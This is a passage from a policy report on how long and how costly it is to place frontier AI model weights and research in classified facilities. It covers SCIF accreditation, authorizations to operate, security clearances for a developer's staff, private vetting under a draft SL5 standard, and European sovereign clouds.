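ICD 705 sets no deadline for accrediting a SCIF, and the public estimates come mostly from firms that advise on SCIFs or build them. Cushman & Wakefield, a real-estate company, estimates that planning, construction and accreditation together take 12 to 24 months or longer in most cases. Stolley and colleagues estimate 12 to 18 months for accreditation alone. Both estimates can be right only if much of the accreditation work happens during planning and construction, as it does in the Navy's process.

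Adamo Security says even the smallest projects very rarely finish in under six months. All these firms have some interest in persuading clients to start early, but their estimates are fairly consistent with the ten to twelve months that AWS took to get its first Top Secret region running in a building the CIA already owned.

The estimates seem to be mostly for offices and leased suites. A new AI data center also needs land, a power connection and a cooling plant, so a large one will probably take more than two years.

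Government construction can be slower still. Cofer and Rau say military construction budgets are fixed three years before building starts, which is why they want a draft security plan so early. If an entire building will be a SCIF, the Navy also requires a finished design before contractors bid. A company spending its own money can avoid both delays.

Making a building secure adds a lot to the cost of an office but little to the cost of an AI data center. Area Development's *Navigating the New Era of SCIF Construction* gives an average cost of $350 to $1,000 per square foot. In the Security Industry Association's *Modernizing the Secure Area* (2026), Isaac Fisher, a facilities security manager at Honeywell Aerospace, says compliant space costs several times as much as ordinary office space.

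At Area Development's prices, a hall of 100,000 square feet would cost $35 million to $100 million. If it held 50 megawatts of AI equipment, the whole project would cost about $1.9 billion, based on the upper estimate of $38 million per megawatt for Amazon's latest government expansion, described below. The secure building would then account for 2 to 5 percent of the total. The true share could easily be higher, because the price range is for SCIFs in general and a data hall has far more pipes and cables to treat, but a developer that can afford the AI equipment can still afford the secure building.

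The main advantage of converting an existing hall is that it already has power and cooling, which may take longer to obtain than anything ICD 705 requires. The specification also lets builders keep existing brick, concrete or cinder block walls if they are as strong as new walls would have to be.

Stolley and colleagues, who assume the tougher shielding rules, warn, however, that a retrofit may cost more than a complete rebuild because shielding has to go into the structure itself. They also warn that nobody can use the space during the work. An AI developer would have to shut down the servers there when it wanted to use them, probably for at least six months, given Adamo Security's experience with small projects.

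Reusing a former SCIF would be quicker. Under ODNI's *ICS 705-2*, a space that lost its accreditation less than a year ago can regain it one time under its original standards, if its owner has kept it secured at the Secret level and it passes an updated review and inspection. A government that expected to need secure halls at short notice could therefore save time by keeping its old ones.

### One server or a power station

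Whether any of these buildings would be big enough depends on what the developer wants to do inside. The weights of a model with one trillion parameters, the numbers that make up those weights, take up one terabyte if each is stored in one byte. A server with eight AI accelerators, the specialized chips that run such models, has about 1.5 terabytes of memory if each chip has 192 gigabytes. The whole model would then fit on one server, with about half a terabyte left for handling users' requests.

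If the server draws 15 kilowatts, it gives off as much heat as ten household space heaters. That is too much for an ordinary office, but a small accredited room could house the server with some extra cooling. One server can handle a limited number of requests at once, so a service for several agencies might need 100 servers.

Training a frontier model takes far more power, hundreds of megawatts or more, because a huge number of accelerators have to work together for weeks or months. The table uses 300 megawatts, which covers the servers but not their cooling.

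| Use | Servers | Accelerators | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| One running copy of the model | 1 | 8 | 15 kilowatts |
| A service for several agencies | 100 | 800 | 1.5 megawatts |
| Frontier training | 20,000 | 160,000 | 300 megawatts |

For a government copy, the building delay could be close to zero if an agency has a suitable room. According to Fisher, American private companies alone have over ten thousand secure areas, though not all are SCIFs and most are presumably offices, laboratories or workshops. Finding the right one could still take a while. GAO, the federal audit office, recommended that ODNI get agencies to report their SCIF inventories on time. ODNI agreed in March 2024, but GAO still listed the recommendation as only partly addressed after reviewing documents ODNI sent over the following year.

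The space needed for an emergency move would depend on what the developer wanted to do with the model afterward. To store the weights, it could put them on a drive in an approved safe. If its researchers were to go on testing and improving the model, they would need much of the computing they had before, which could mean tens or hundreds of megawatts inside the secure shell. A secure training campus would need the full amount of computing from the start.

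### Amazon's 1.3 gigawatts

The largest announced addition to this kind of capacity is Amazon's. In November 2025, the company said it would invest up to $50 billion to add nearly 1.3 gigawatts of AI and supercomputing capacity for US government customers. The capacity will be spread across its Top Secret and Secret regions and GovCloud, its regions for sensitive but unclassified work. Customers will be able to train, adapt and run models there, using Amazon's own chips or Nvidia's.

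If Amazon split this power evenly, each of the three groups of regions would get about 430 megawatts, which is more than in the training example above and enough for frontier training. But Amazon has not said how it will divide the total, and GovCloud could well get the most because more agencies can use it. Each group also has data centers in several places, so there may be no single classified site with hundreds of megawatts. Developers can link sites for training, but every link would then need protection too.

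Amazon planned to break ground in 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon to Spend $50 Billion to Expand AI Services to US Agencies* (2025) reported that the project would "ultimately" provide 1.3 gigawatts, which suggests it will open in stages. The announcement gave no completion date. Even if Amazon started building on schedule, little of the new capacity is likely to be running by late 2026, so an emergency plan should not count on it yet.

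The new capacity is also for government customers. A developer that needed a few hundred megawatts in an emergency would probably have to displace some of them, unless the government had reserved space in advance. Amazon would have little reason to leave expensive chips idle unless someone paid it to.

### CoreWeave and Leidos

CoreWeave and Leidos plan to use SCIF-accredited data centers, which might avoid much of the building delay. CoreWeave would supply the same kind of cloud it rents to AI developers, including equipment for training (CoreWeave 2026). Leidos would help with accreditation and connect the service to the agencies' work.

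This could save a year or more if the data halls are already built and have enough power. The companies have not named the data centers or given their capacity or an opening date. They say the agencies' missions and federal funding will determine how much computing they install, so the amount may depend on what Congress funds.

Constantin said the project was constrained by clearance, not chips. That is plausible for a service of a few megawatts for intelligence analysts, where the hardware is easy to buy but permission to run it is hard to get. It is less convincing for frontier training, because a hall accredited for ordinary servers may have only a small fraction of the power and cooling that AI chips would need in the same floor space. Adding power and cooling means cutting new holes in the accredited shell. That work would need its own construction security plan and the accrediting official's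 approval, which would bring back some of the building delay.

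## Authorization to operate: who approves a classified cloud and how long it takes

Even in an accredited building, a system can't hold classified data until an authorizing official weighs the risk of a breach against the system's benefits and signs an authorization to operate (ATO). Companies can prepare the evidence and test the system, but only a government employee can accept the risk.

Authorizing officials are in short supply. *Outpaced* (Carroll 2026), a study of the authorization process written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reports that one official may be responsible for hundreds of systems with only a handful of staff. Developers can't hire more of these officials, so adding staff to write the documents doesn't get them signed any faster.

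### From category to signature

The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies both use versions of the Risk Management Framework, a procedure from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). For a classified system, the steps are roughly these:

1. The system's owner categorizes it by how much harm a breach could do. Under CNSSI 1253, the government's instruction for national security systems, the owner rates the system low, moderate or high on each of three things: confidentiality (keeping the data secret), integrity (keeping it unaltered) and availability (keeping the system running).
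2. The owner selects security controls, which are specific requirements such as encrypting stored data or reviewing access logs. They come from NIST SP 800-53, a catalog of more than 1,000. CNSSI 1253 turns the three ratings into a starting list, and extra sets called overlays add controls for particular kinds of information, including classified information. Most military and intelligence systems end up with several hundred.
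3. Engineers put the controls in place and collect evidence, such as scan results and written access policies.
4. An independent assessor checks whether the controls work and reports the weaknesses.
5. The authorizing official reads the report and decides.
6. Staff monitor the system for as long as it runs, fix new weaknesses and report significant changes.

The second step involves more guesswork than it should. Carroll found that many officials care most about a small subset of the controls but rarely publish which ones, so a company may spend months on requirements that its official would have let it postpone.

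ICD 503 governs intelligence systems. ODNI signed the current version, *Intelligence Community Information Environment Risk Management*, in October 2024. The head of each agency can appoint authorizing officials, normally starting with the chief information officer (CIO). The authorizing official appoints an assessor, who cannot also approve the system.

The official can authorize the system, authorize it with conditions or refuse. The conditions could let a system start running while its operator fixes a list of weaknesses. A deputy can sign only if a breach would do moderate harm at worst. The theft of a frontier model's weights could easily count as worse than that, so the senior official would probably have to make the decision. ICD 503 also requires separate approval on each network, so approval on a Secret network does not carry over to a Top Secret one.

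### Two approvals for the Pentagon's Secret clouds

The Pentagon approves commercial clouds in two steps. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) first grants the cloud service a provisional authorization, which covers the risk of the service itself. Each military office that wants to use the service then needs an authorization to operate (ATO) from its own official, which covers the risk of putting that office's data and software there.

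DISA's *DoD Cloud Authorization Process* (2024), a set of slides, describes the first approval. A military office sponsors the service and provides at least two analysts for the review. DISA checks the plans, and an accredited outside firm tests the service. A joint team from DISA and the sponsor reviews the results while the provider fixes problems and retests. A Pentagon working group comments on the recommendation, and DISA's authorizing official decides. DISA doesn't say how long these steps take, but it warns that analysts with little experience of the framework will prolong the review.

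The provisional authorization has an expiry date. To keep it, the provider must undergo monthly monitoring and annual assessments and deal with vulnerabilities within 30, 90 or 180 days.

At IL6, the level for Secret data, a new provider must also complete certain steps in order. DISA's *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025) explains that a company can't get an IL6 authorization until its data center has a facility clearance, and can't get the clearance without a classified contract. AWS and Microsoft already have cleared facilities, so they can skip this. An AI developer that wanted approval for its own data center could not, so it would face the contract delay and then the authorization delay, with little overlap.

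DISA's rules allow some flexibility when a service is needed urgently. The Pentagon's CIO can waive the requirement for a provisional authorization before a contract award. A service that will run inside a government facility can also win its contract first, as long as it gets its authorization before it goes into use.

Two regions authorized at IL6 may have met different standards. Microsoft advertises its Secret cloud as authorized at high confidentiality and high integrity. DoD Cyber Exchange's *Current Cloud Service Providers* (2025) rates the AWS Secret Region as moderate. DISA's January 2025 guide set the IL6 baseline at high and gave existing services until the end of that year to meet its updated requirements, so AWS has probably upgraded since. DISA issued another edition in December 2025, according to Knox Systems' *DoD Cloud Computing SRG*, a vendor's guide.

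### What a new application inherits

An office that puts a new application in an authorized region inherits the controls that the provider has already satisfied, such as those for physical security, and its authorizing official reviews only what the application adds. Carroll reports that inheritance can cover more than 80 percent of the required controls for software designed to run on a government-approved platform.

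Suppose an Army office wants an AI model to answer analysts' questions about Secret documents. It rents machines in an approved Secret region and installs the model itself. The work would divide roughly as follows.

| Part of the system | Inherited from the region | Left for the Army office |
|---|---|---|
| Building | Guards, locks, alarms, power | Nothing |
| Machines and network | Servers, storage, the software that divides servers among customers | Settings of its own virtual machines and network |
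| Model software | Nothing | Operating system, the program that runs the model, security patches |
| Model weights | Protection of the disks they sit on | Who can read or copy the files, and who holds the encryption keys |
| Questions and answers | Protection of the disks they sit on | User accounts, logs, and which documents each user may see |

If 400 controls applied and the office inherited 80 percent of them, it would have to produce evidence for the remaining 80 controls. The number would probably be higher here, because the 80 percent figure is for a platform where someone has already secured the operating system and other basic software, and this office has rented bare machines.

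The share of controls that an application inherits is also a poor measure of how much of its risk is covered. Many of the remaining controls concern who can copy the model weights, which matters more to a developer worried about theft than the region's backup power. An official who approved the application quickly because it inherited most of its controls could miss the most important ones.

If the developer instead sold the model as a finished service to many military offices, DISA would require the service to have its own provisional authorization, even on a region that already has one. That would take more work at the start, but each customer would then have much less to approve, mainly its user accounts and its policies for using the service.

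Approval of one version of the model may not cover the next. Programs have to document significant changes and may have to submit them for review, but Carroll notes that nobody has defined "significant" precisely. New weights running in the same software could be judged significant or not. Developers release new models every few months, so an official who demanded a full review each time could keep analysts a version or two behind.

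Testing each update outside the classified region also has drawbacks. Programs often build an unclassified replica of a system to do this, and the replica needs its own ATO. If the replica contained the real weights, the developer would be keeping another copy of them in a less protected place.

### How long approval takes

Nobody seems to know how long an ATO takes on average. Carroll searched public records and internal government repositories and found no benchmarks for the whole process or for any single stage.

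The estimates that exist use different starting points. Program managers tend to count from the contract award, authorizing officials from the arrival of a complete set of documents, and contractors from the day they learn what the official wants. The same approval could therefore be reported as taking three months or 18. This also makes it hard to judge the reported cut in the wait for AI vendors from 18 months to under three.

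Public dates give only rough upper limits on how long it takes to approve a new region. AWS took ten to twelve months to install its first Top Secret region and get it approved, so approval alone took less time, unless AWS started the paperwork during its dispute with IBM. Google announced its Top Secret authorization about ten months after the JWCC deadline for submitting documents, so approval took at most about ten months if Google met the deadline.

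There is even less evidence about new services in an existing region. An AWS employee told Carroll that the lengthy process delays services in the company's Secret and Top Secret regions, but gave no figure.

The best evidence on approval times is for new applications, and those times vary widely. Approval can take months or more than a year, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How ’26 Defense Policy Bill Takes Aim at Speed*. Carroll cites a cybersecurity firm's internal survey of 20 projects for several federal organizations, in which the longest project took 36 months. More than half of the projects were delayed because people were waiting for passwords or access to an official's website. The survey covers only one firm's clients, who may have had harder cases than most.

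Some programs advertise an "ATO in a day". Carroll found that nearly all of these programs had already done the slow part: they had an official who knew them, an approved platform and automated tools to produce the evidence. An AI company on its first classified project would have none of these unless it worked through a partner that had them.

### Why classified regions offer fewer services

A cloud region offers many separate services, such as databases, storage systems and tools for running software across many machines, but classified regions have fewer of them. When Microsoft announced its IL6 authorization, Azure Government Secret had more than 35 services, while Microsoft had 101 authorized at the highest federal level for unclassified clouds. By August 2021, when Azure Government Top Secret opened with just over 60 services, the Secret version had 73. Those appear to be the latest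 public totals for either. Microsoft now lists more than 200 Azure products on its website, but the dates are too far apart for a precise comparison.

Part of the gap at AWS was in the types of service authorized. On the 2025 list from DoD Cyber Exchange, the company's unclassified government regions were authorized for infrastructure, platforms and finished software, while its Secret region was authorized only for infrastructure, meaning basic machines, storage and networks. A military customer that wanted platforms or software in the Secret region would have had to build them or find another supplier.

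Authorization is one cause of the gap, because a provider has to get each service approved again at each classification level. Isolation is another, because a commercial service may rely on the public internet or on other services that the classified region lacks, and engineers have to remove those dependencies before it will work. Classified regions also have far fewer customers to share the cost, so providers start with the services agencies want most.

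Fewer services can mean weaker security as well as less convenience. The AWS employee told Carroll that slow approvals "hinder our ability to provide more secure architectures" in the government regions. AWS has an obvious interest in quicker approval, but the complaint is plausible because a provider's commercial customers may get an improved design a year before the intelligence agencies do.

A classified cloud would probably have the basics an AI developer needs to run a finished model. Microsoft included Kubernetes, widely used software for running programs across many machines, in its Top Secret region from the start. Moving a research team would be harder, because its tools may depend on dozens of commercial services, and somebody would have to replace each missing one or get it approved.

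### When one agency accepts another's approval

Reciprocity means that one agency accepts another's security assessment instead of repeating it. It is the main way to avoid a fresh review for every customer, and ICD 503 strongly encourages it. Intelligence agencies must accept each other's assessments as far as practical, unless the receiving agency's official thinks more tests are necessary. The receiving agency should still test whatever is different about the system in its new setting.

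The directive sets a firmer rule for allies, under which American intelligence agencies must accept the authorization decisions of their Five Eyes partners (Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand) for those countries' own systems that hold American intelligence at an equivalent classification. An agency that objects to another's decision can take it to the intelligence agencies' CIO, who mediates and can make recommendations to the agency's head.

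Officials have some reason to be careful about relying on a colleague's assessment. The agencies' systems connect to one another, so ODNI treats a risk accepted by one agency as effectively accepted by all. An official who relies on a poor assessment could let an intruder into several agencies.

In the military, reciprocity often fails for administrative reasons. Carroll reports that officials want different controls and forms even for similar systems. They can't search one another's records, so they may not know that an assessment exists, and they gain little by trusting it if they do. Programs often give up on reciprocity and upload the same documents into a new application. A military system that holds SCI also needs a second authorization from an intelligence official, although a few officials can grant both.

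One agency's approval of a cloud can fail to extend to another agency, as with the newest cloud for nuclear weapons work. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) runs the American nuclear weapons laboratories and plants. Much of its information is Restricted Data, a legal category for information about nuclear weapons and nuclear material that is separate from the ordinary Secret label. On June 30, 2026, NNSA (2026) announced that a cloud it had set up with AWS was the first to receive "enterprise authorization" for Secret/Restricted Data.

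AWS had been running a Secret region for more than eight years by then. Approval may have taken much less time than that, since NNSA might not have wanted a cloud for most of those years. NNSA did not say how long approval took or how much it reused from AWS's earlier authorizations. But the announcement shows that AWS needed further approval to hold nuclear secrets, even though it was already approved to hold military secrets at the same level.

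With the enterprise authorization, each laboratory presumably does not have to approve the underlying cloud separately. NNSA plans to use the cloud for AI work under the Genesis Mission, a federal program to speed up science with AI. Even a model that has run on a laboratory's own classified supercomputer, as OpenAI's o3 has on Venado, would probably need some review before moving to the cloud, because the machines, users and connections would be different.

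### The Pentagon's attempts to speed things up

Katie Arrington, then the Pentagon's acting CIO, said in 2025 that she was "blowing up" the framework and called ATOs stupid and archaic. That September, the department announced a replacement that relies on automation and continuous monitoring, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Unveils New Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct*.

The replacement keeps more of the old framework than Arrington suggested. A chart in DoD CIO's *Cyber Security Risk Management Construct* matches its five phases to the old steps. The design phase, for example, covers preparation, categorization and control selection, and the test phase covers assessment. The bigger changes come near the end, where security staff can connect a system in isolation if it isn't ready for full access, automated tools then monitor it continuously, and a watch officer can disconnect it if the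 risk gets too high.

Congress instead put pressure on the officials. Section 1521 of the defense act for fiscal year 2026 requires time limits for officials who authorize cloud systems, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). Carroll adds that the act provides for appeals, written explanations of delays and regular reports to Congress. The House version of the bill left the time limit to the Pentagon's CIO, so the effect may depend on how strict a limit the CIO sets.

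These requirements do not bind the intelligence officials who authorize systems under ICD 503, so the requirements may have little effect on Top Secret regions. Carroll suggests that the intelligence agencies can already be quicker because they have flatter organizations and a single process.

The changes are too recent to show results. GovCIO Media & Research's *Pentagon CIO Says RMF, ATO Reforms Underway* reports that Kirsten Davies, the current CIO, has described the overhaul as still under way. The House Armed Services Committee has also proposed a "rapid deployment framework" specifically for AI models in its fiscal 2027 defense bill.

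### Less paperwork or less scrutiny

Supporters of faster approval argue that most of the delay does not improve security. A program can spend months finding an official with the right authority, getting access to the official's website and learning which forms to complete before anyone examines the system. By the time the official reads the documents, the software may have changed. Carroll describes assessors who demand hardware records that make no sense for a cloud, and expects them to struggle even more with AI.

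Delays in approval can also do harm. Carroll quotes a former intelligence officer who believed that civilians had died because of faulty software while critical fixes were waiting for approval.

The argument for going slowly is that an official has little power over a program once it has its ATO. Some officials refuse to sign early because they expect the security work to stop when they do. Programs already look for the official who will ask the fewest questions, a practice known as "authorizing official shopping". A strict deadline could weaken scrutiny further if an official with hundreds of systems to review started signing authorizations without reading the supporting documents.

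Continuous monitoring partly addresses this objection because it can catch problems that the first review missed. It is less reassuring for model weights, since disconnecting a system after a theft doesn't bring the copy back. Carroll wants much faster approval but rejects an earlier proposal from the Defense Innovation Board, a Pentagon advisory group, to skip compliance checks before authorization. She argues similarly that a fine can't undo the loss of sensitive data.

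The best place to save time is therefore before the assessor arrives. Carroll estimates that this stage takes a disproportionate share of the time in a newcomer's first ATO, and shortening it would not reduce scrutiny. Yet she finds that the reforms have barely changed it. Her first recommendation is that agencies publish which officials can approve what, and which controls they consider critical.

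In an emergency, an official could probably sign very quickly. Carroll reports that some assessments amount to a phone call, and although ICD 503 requires an assessment before every decision, it sets no minimum length. In that sense, the authorization delay is the easiest of the five to shorten by order. But after only two days of testing, the official would know much less about whether a spy could copy the weights, and the developer would be relying on that official's signature when moving them.

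## Clearances for the people who run and use the region

The government usually takes months to clear the people who will work on a system, though an official under enough pressure can approve the system itself in days. Operators need clearances because the privileges they use to administer servers and watch for intruders often let them read or copy almost anything. Maintenance staff need them because they may handle drives that still hold data, and users need them because they type in classified questions and read the answers.

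Developers may also need clearances. They can write software outside the region and send it in, but when a model fails on a classified question, the error log may contain the question. Whoever reads that log then needs a clearance. Developers can sometimes avoid this by reproducing the fault outside the region with unclassified data.

### Three kinds of permission

A personal clearance makes someone eligible to see information up to a certain level, but they can see only what their job requires. Normally only US citizens qualify. The government can give a foreign national limited access in rare cases, but not to Top Secret material.

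For access to SCI, the restricted intelligence material, an agency must also nominate the person, approve the access and brief them on the rules. The March 2026 minutes of NISPPAC, a committee of officials and contractors that advises on industrial security, record complaints that the military departments had left problems with nominations unresolved for over a year (NISPPAC, 2026). A pilot in the Department of the Air Force cut processing times by 60 to 80 percent, which suggests that much of the delay is avoidable.

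A facility clearance makes a company, rather than a building, eligible for classified work. An AI developer whose staff worked entirely inside an AWS region would still need one, because its employees could not otherwise handle classified information as part of their jobs.

### Clearing the company

Jones explains in *Getting a Facility Clearance* that a company cannot apply for its own facility clearance. A government office or a cleared contractor has to sponsor the company and show that it needs classified access. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) then reviews the company.

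The company has 20 days to submit its ownership and governance documents, and its key managers have until day 45 to apply for their own clearances, according to *Getting a Facility Clearance & Considering FOCI* (Kitzman, 2025). At a minimum, DCSA has to clear the senior manager, the security officer and the official responsible for insider threats. It also decides whether other influential people, who can include even a silent investor with a veto on the board, need clearances or must formally give up access.

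DCSA also looks for foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI). A company is under FOCI if a foreign interest has the power to affect its management in a way that could expose classified information or harm classified work. The power counts even if nobody has used it, and it can come from a contract as well as from shares.

Remedies for foreign ownership range from a board resolution to a proxy agreement, under which US citizens vote the foreign owner's shares. Cooley GO's *Facility Security Clearance Basics*, a law firm's guide, warns that negotiating a remedy lengthens the clearance process. An AI developer with investors and customers in many countries could have a lot to negotiate. One industry representative told NISPPAC that companies need months of internal work to answer the ownership form's question about agreements with foreign persons.

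DCSA publishes no average time for the whole process. Jones reports that it issued 1,132 facility clearances in fiscal 2025 and had 247 cases pending, down from earlier counts of 307 and 482. DCSA sends back about two-thirds of the packages it receives because something is missing or incomplete.

In June 2026, DCSA (2026) set a goal of vetting 90 percent of companies within 14 days of receiving their packages, and the rest within 30. It also wants to put any FOCI remedy in place within 45 days on average. If it met both goals, a developer with foreign investors might complete both steps in about two months. But DCSA is counting on a new computer system it hopes to finish by the end of fiscal 2027, and Jones notes that GAO does not expect the part for facility clearances until fiscal 2028.

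DCSA can grant an interim facility clearance faster than a full one, but its handbook rules this out for companies with unresolved FOCI, which could well include an AI developer. A limited clearance for a single contract is also faster and looks more promising in an emergency, though the agency that wants the work has to show a compelling need and accept the risk.

Developers that already do classified work should have a facility clearance, so they can skip most of this.

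### How long personal clearances take

The times below run from the start of the application to the final decision. The government-wide figures come from the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) by the Performance Accountability Council, which oversees federal vetting. The contractor figures for late 2025 come from ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026), and the latest contractor figures come from a later ClearanceJobs article. Both articles used DCSA data.

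| Group and period | Cases counted | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-wide, July–September 2024 | Fastest 90% | 96 days | 183 days |
| Government-wide, July–September 2025 | Fastest 90% | 109 days | 220 days |
| Government-wide, October–December 2025 | Fastest 90% | 92 days | 205 days |
| Government-wide, January–March 2026 | Fastest 90% | 85 days | 148 days |
| Contractors, October–December 2025 | Fastest 90% | 156 days | 227 days |
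| Contractors, latest 2026 figures | All | 197 days | 243 days |

The government-wide wait for a Top Secret clearance grew until late 2025 and then fell by about a third. Contractors, who would include an AI developer's staff, wait longer than the average applicant. Their latest reported times are longer than those for late 2025, but DCSA has started counting the slowest tenth of cases, so it is unclear how much the wait has actually grown.

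Some of the government's figures for clearance times may be wrong. GAO has cited a 2023 inspector general review of seven intelligence organizations, which found that several had not accurately recorded how long clearances took.

Most of a contractor's wait now comes after the investigation. In the latest figures, investigators take an average of 97 days on a Top Secret case, and officials then take 126 days to read the file and decide. A DCSA official told NISPPAC that investigators had worked through their backlog and passed many cases to the deciding officials, who were about 12,000 cases behind by March 2026.

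In an emergency, the government could process clearances for an AI developer's staff first. DCSA had about 121,000 investigations in its inventory in the spring of 2026, so another 200 would add less than 0.2 percent. Giving them priority would remove most of the waiting, but investigators would still have to find and interview people who knew each applicant.

### Starting before the final decision

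An interim clearance lets someone begin classified work while the investigation continues. Officials base it on the application form, fingerprints and a few of the most useful database checks. It generally covers ordinary classified information at the level granted, but ClearanceJobs' *Security Clearance Frequently Asked Questions* notes that officials grant interim SCI access only in very limited circumstances. The government can withdraw an interim clearance if the investigation turns up a problem.

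In the spring of 2026, agencies took an average of 11 days to make preliminary decisions for Secret-level positions and 24 days for Top Secret ones, according to the Performance Accountability Council. These decisions let people start work but do not always let them see classified material, so interim clearances for contractors may take longer. DefenseScoop reports that the Pentagon plans to use interim clearances more widely.

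People who already have a clearance can often transfer it to a new job at the same or a lower level. Transfers within the Pentagon take up to two days, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026). But an unresolved alert from the automated checks that run on cleared staff can delay a transfer, and intelligence agencies may repeat much of the vetting for people they hire directly. That vetting takes nine to 12 months on average, and an existing clearance may not shorten it, according to the U.S. Intelligence Community's *Security Clearance Process*, a page for job applicants.

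A person without a clearance can enter a classified building with an escort, who has to keep classified information out of the visitor's sight. This works well for a technician fixing a cooling pump, but it is little help to a developer who needs to read a classified log, because an escort cannot authorize access to it.

### Two hundred people

Suppose an AI developer that already has a facility clearance moves its work into a classified region, and 200 of its staff need access. Eighty of them are not US citizens, and ten of the citizens already have Top Secret clearances with SCI access. The other 110 citizens have to apply.

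The number of non-citizens is an assumption, not an estimate from staff records, and so is the number of people already cleared. AI companies recruit heavily abroad, and the share of non-citizens probably differs a good deal from one company to the next.

Two official figures help with the other 110. About 80 percent of the federal workers who go through vetting can start on a preliminary decision, according to the Performance Accountability Council. The head of the Pentagon office that hears clearance appeals told NISPPAC that 98 percent of applications and reinvestigations end favorably. If both rates held for the developer's staff, the result would be roughly this:

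| Staff | Number | Secret region | Top Secret region with SCI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already cleared | 10 | Within days | Within days |
| Citizens who get an interim clearance | 88 | Within a few weeks | After about eight months |
| Citizens who have to wait for a final decision | 20 | After six or seven months | After about eight months |
| Citizens the government turns down | 2 | Not at all | Not at all |
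| Non-citizens | 80 | Not at all, with rare exceptions | Not at all |

In a Secret region, 98 of the 200 could be working within a few weeks, but only ten could in a Top Secret region that requires SCI access. Most of the others would wait eight months, plus the time to approve their SCI access.

The result for the Secret region depends heavily on citizenship. If only 50 of the 200 people were non-citizens, 122 could start within a few weeks. If 120 were non-citizens, 66 could. The number for the Top Secret region would still be ten in both cases, because it depends on how many people already have the right access.

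The 80 percent rate is probably too high. It covers many kinds of federal workers, and only about half of the agencies supplied data. AI researchers may be more likely than most applicants to have relatives and colleagues abroad, which gives officials more to check before they grant an interim clearance.

The totals also don't show which people the team would lose. If the engineer who best understands the training software is Canadian, clearing 98 colleagues may not be enough to keep the work going. Non-citizens could still write code outside the region or test ideas on less sensitive models, but they couldn't help directly when something broke inside the region.

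### Private vetting

A developer could instead build its own secure site and do its own vetting. In their March 2026 draft of an SL5 standard, Thiergart and colleagues set out five sensitivity levels for staff, based on how close each job comes to the model weights and other critical systems:

- **SenL-1 and SenL-2**, which begin with ordinary corporate access, require a standard nondisclosure agreement and consent to monitoring.
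- **SenL-3** adds a duty to report foreign contacts and limits on second jobs.
- **SenL-4** adds interviews with the person and their references, notice of travel, and a commitment to get a second person's approval for critical operations.
- **SenL-5** is for custodians of the weights. It adds special handling rules, intensive monitoring of their work on protected systems, and restrictions after they leave the company.

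Everyone fills in a private version of the SF-86, the government's long background-check form. The company repeats its checks every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5.

A private system could be faster, since the company would not have to wait in DCSA's queue. It might also admit non-citizens whom the government would exclude, if the company and its government partners were comfortable with that. However, Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* suggests that stricter screening of AI staff may need exemptions from employment law, and points to the rules for nuclear plants as a precedent.

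Thiergart and colleagues call their system the strongest feasible private approximation of government clearances, but they doubt that it is strong enough. A company can interview an applicant's former manager, but it can use only records it may lawfully obtain, so it can't search intelligence files for signs of recruitment by a foreign spy service. The draft therefore leaves open whether developers will need classified contracts, shared government information or a new law to vet people properly. Government vetting doesn't guarantee security either, since cleared insiders have leaked secrets.

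Adding government clearances later would create a timing problem. The task force behind the draft wants developers to be able to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to, but a contractor's Top Secret clearance currently takes about eight months on average. To meet that target, staff would have to apply before the company made its decision, and they would need someone willing to sponsor clearances for work that had not started.

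### How many people need to get in

A developer could avoid most of these delays by clearing only a small team. Perhaps 20 custodians could look after the machines and the weights, while everyone else used the model through a restricted interface that didn't let them copy it. Nevo favors admitting only vetted people who are needed to run the site, and wants the government to speed up clearances for key AI staff. A small team would also give a spy service fewer people to bribe or threaten, and the developer could choose custodians who were already cleared or likely to pass quickly.

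This would suit a government copy of a finished model quite well. The developer might need only a few cleared engineers to install it and fix faults, and the agency's analysts would usually have clearances already. It could also work in an emergency if the aim were only to store the weights securely.

This argument is much less convincing if the developer wants to continue its research, because staff who fine-tune a model or study its internal workings need systems with direct access to the weights. Thiergart and colleagues would keep those systems in a separate enclave, where researchers could run only code that had been tested and digitally signed. That would limit what each person could take, but the enclave would still have to serve many researchers.

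Their rules for entering the building make it even harder to keep the team small. Anyone using the protected network must be inside a secure zone, even if they never touch the weights. Only people with SenL-5 may enter without an escort, and at least two authorized people must be present at all times. If each custodian could escort five researchers at once, a site with 180 researchers would need 36 custodians per shift. With only 20, the developer would have to vet far more people to the highest level or let far fewer researchers in.

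Restricting research to a small group would also reduce safety if it shut out the people best able to find dangerous behavior in the model. AI may eventually ease the problem. The draft's main use case is a developer close to automating its research, with models writing and running experiments in confined parts of the network. Such a developer might need fewer people inside, but they would have to understand the work well enough to check it.

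## Sovereign clouds in Europe, Australia and NATO

AWS and Microsoft built the American classified regions to keep government secrets from foreign spies. Sovereign clouds, by contrast, are mostly meant to keep a country from losing control of its data and public services by relying too heavily on foreign cloud companies.

A cloud can be sovereign without being secret. AWS lets anyone open an account on its European Sovereign Cloud, and the French government's advice on using sovereign clouds does not cover classified systems.

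### Foreign law, foreign operators and loss of service

Sovereign clouds guard against some or all of these risks:

- **Foreign law:** a court or agency abroad orders the provider to hand over a customer's data. The usual example is the US CLOUD Act of 2018. It applies to any provider with operations or a legal presence in the United States, according to AWS's *Frequently Asked Questions* about its European cloud.
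- **Foreign operators:** the people who run the machines live abroad or answer to a foreign company, and could read or copy what is on them.
- **Loss of service:** a foreign government or supplier cuts the country off, for example through export controls. People often call this a kill switch.

Encryption gives limited protection against the cloud provider itself. Vincent Strubel, head of the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, told a parliamentary inquiry in April 2026 that a cloud has to decrypt data to work on it, so the key sits in the cloud with the data and the provider can get at both, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 35* (2026). Confidential computing is meant to fix this by using special hardware to hide data from the provider even while it is in use. Strubel thought it was not yet reliable or widely usable enough to remove the need to trust the provider.

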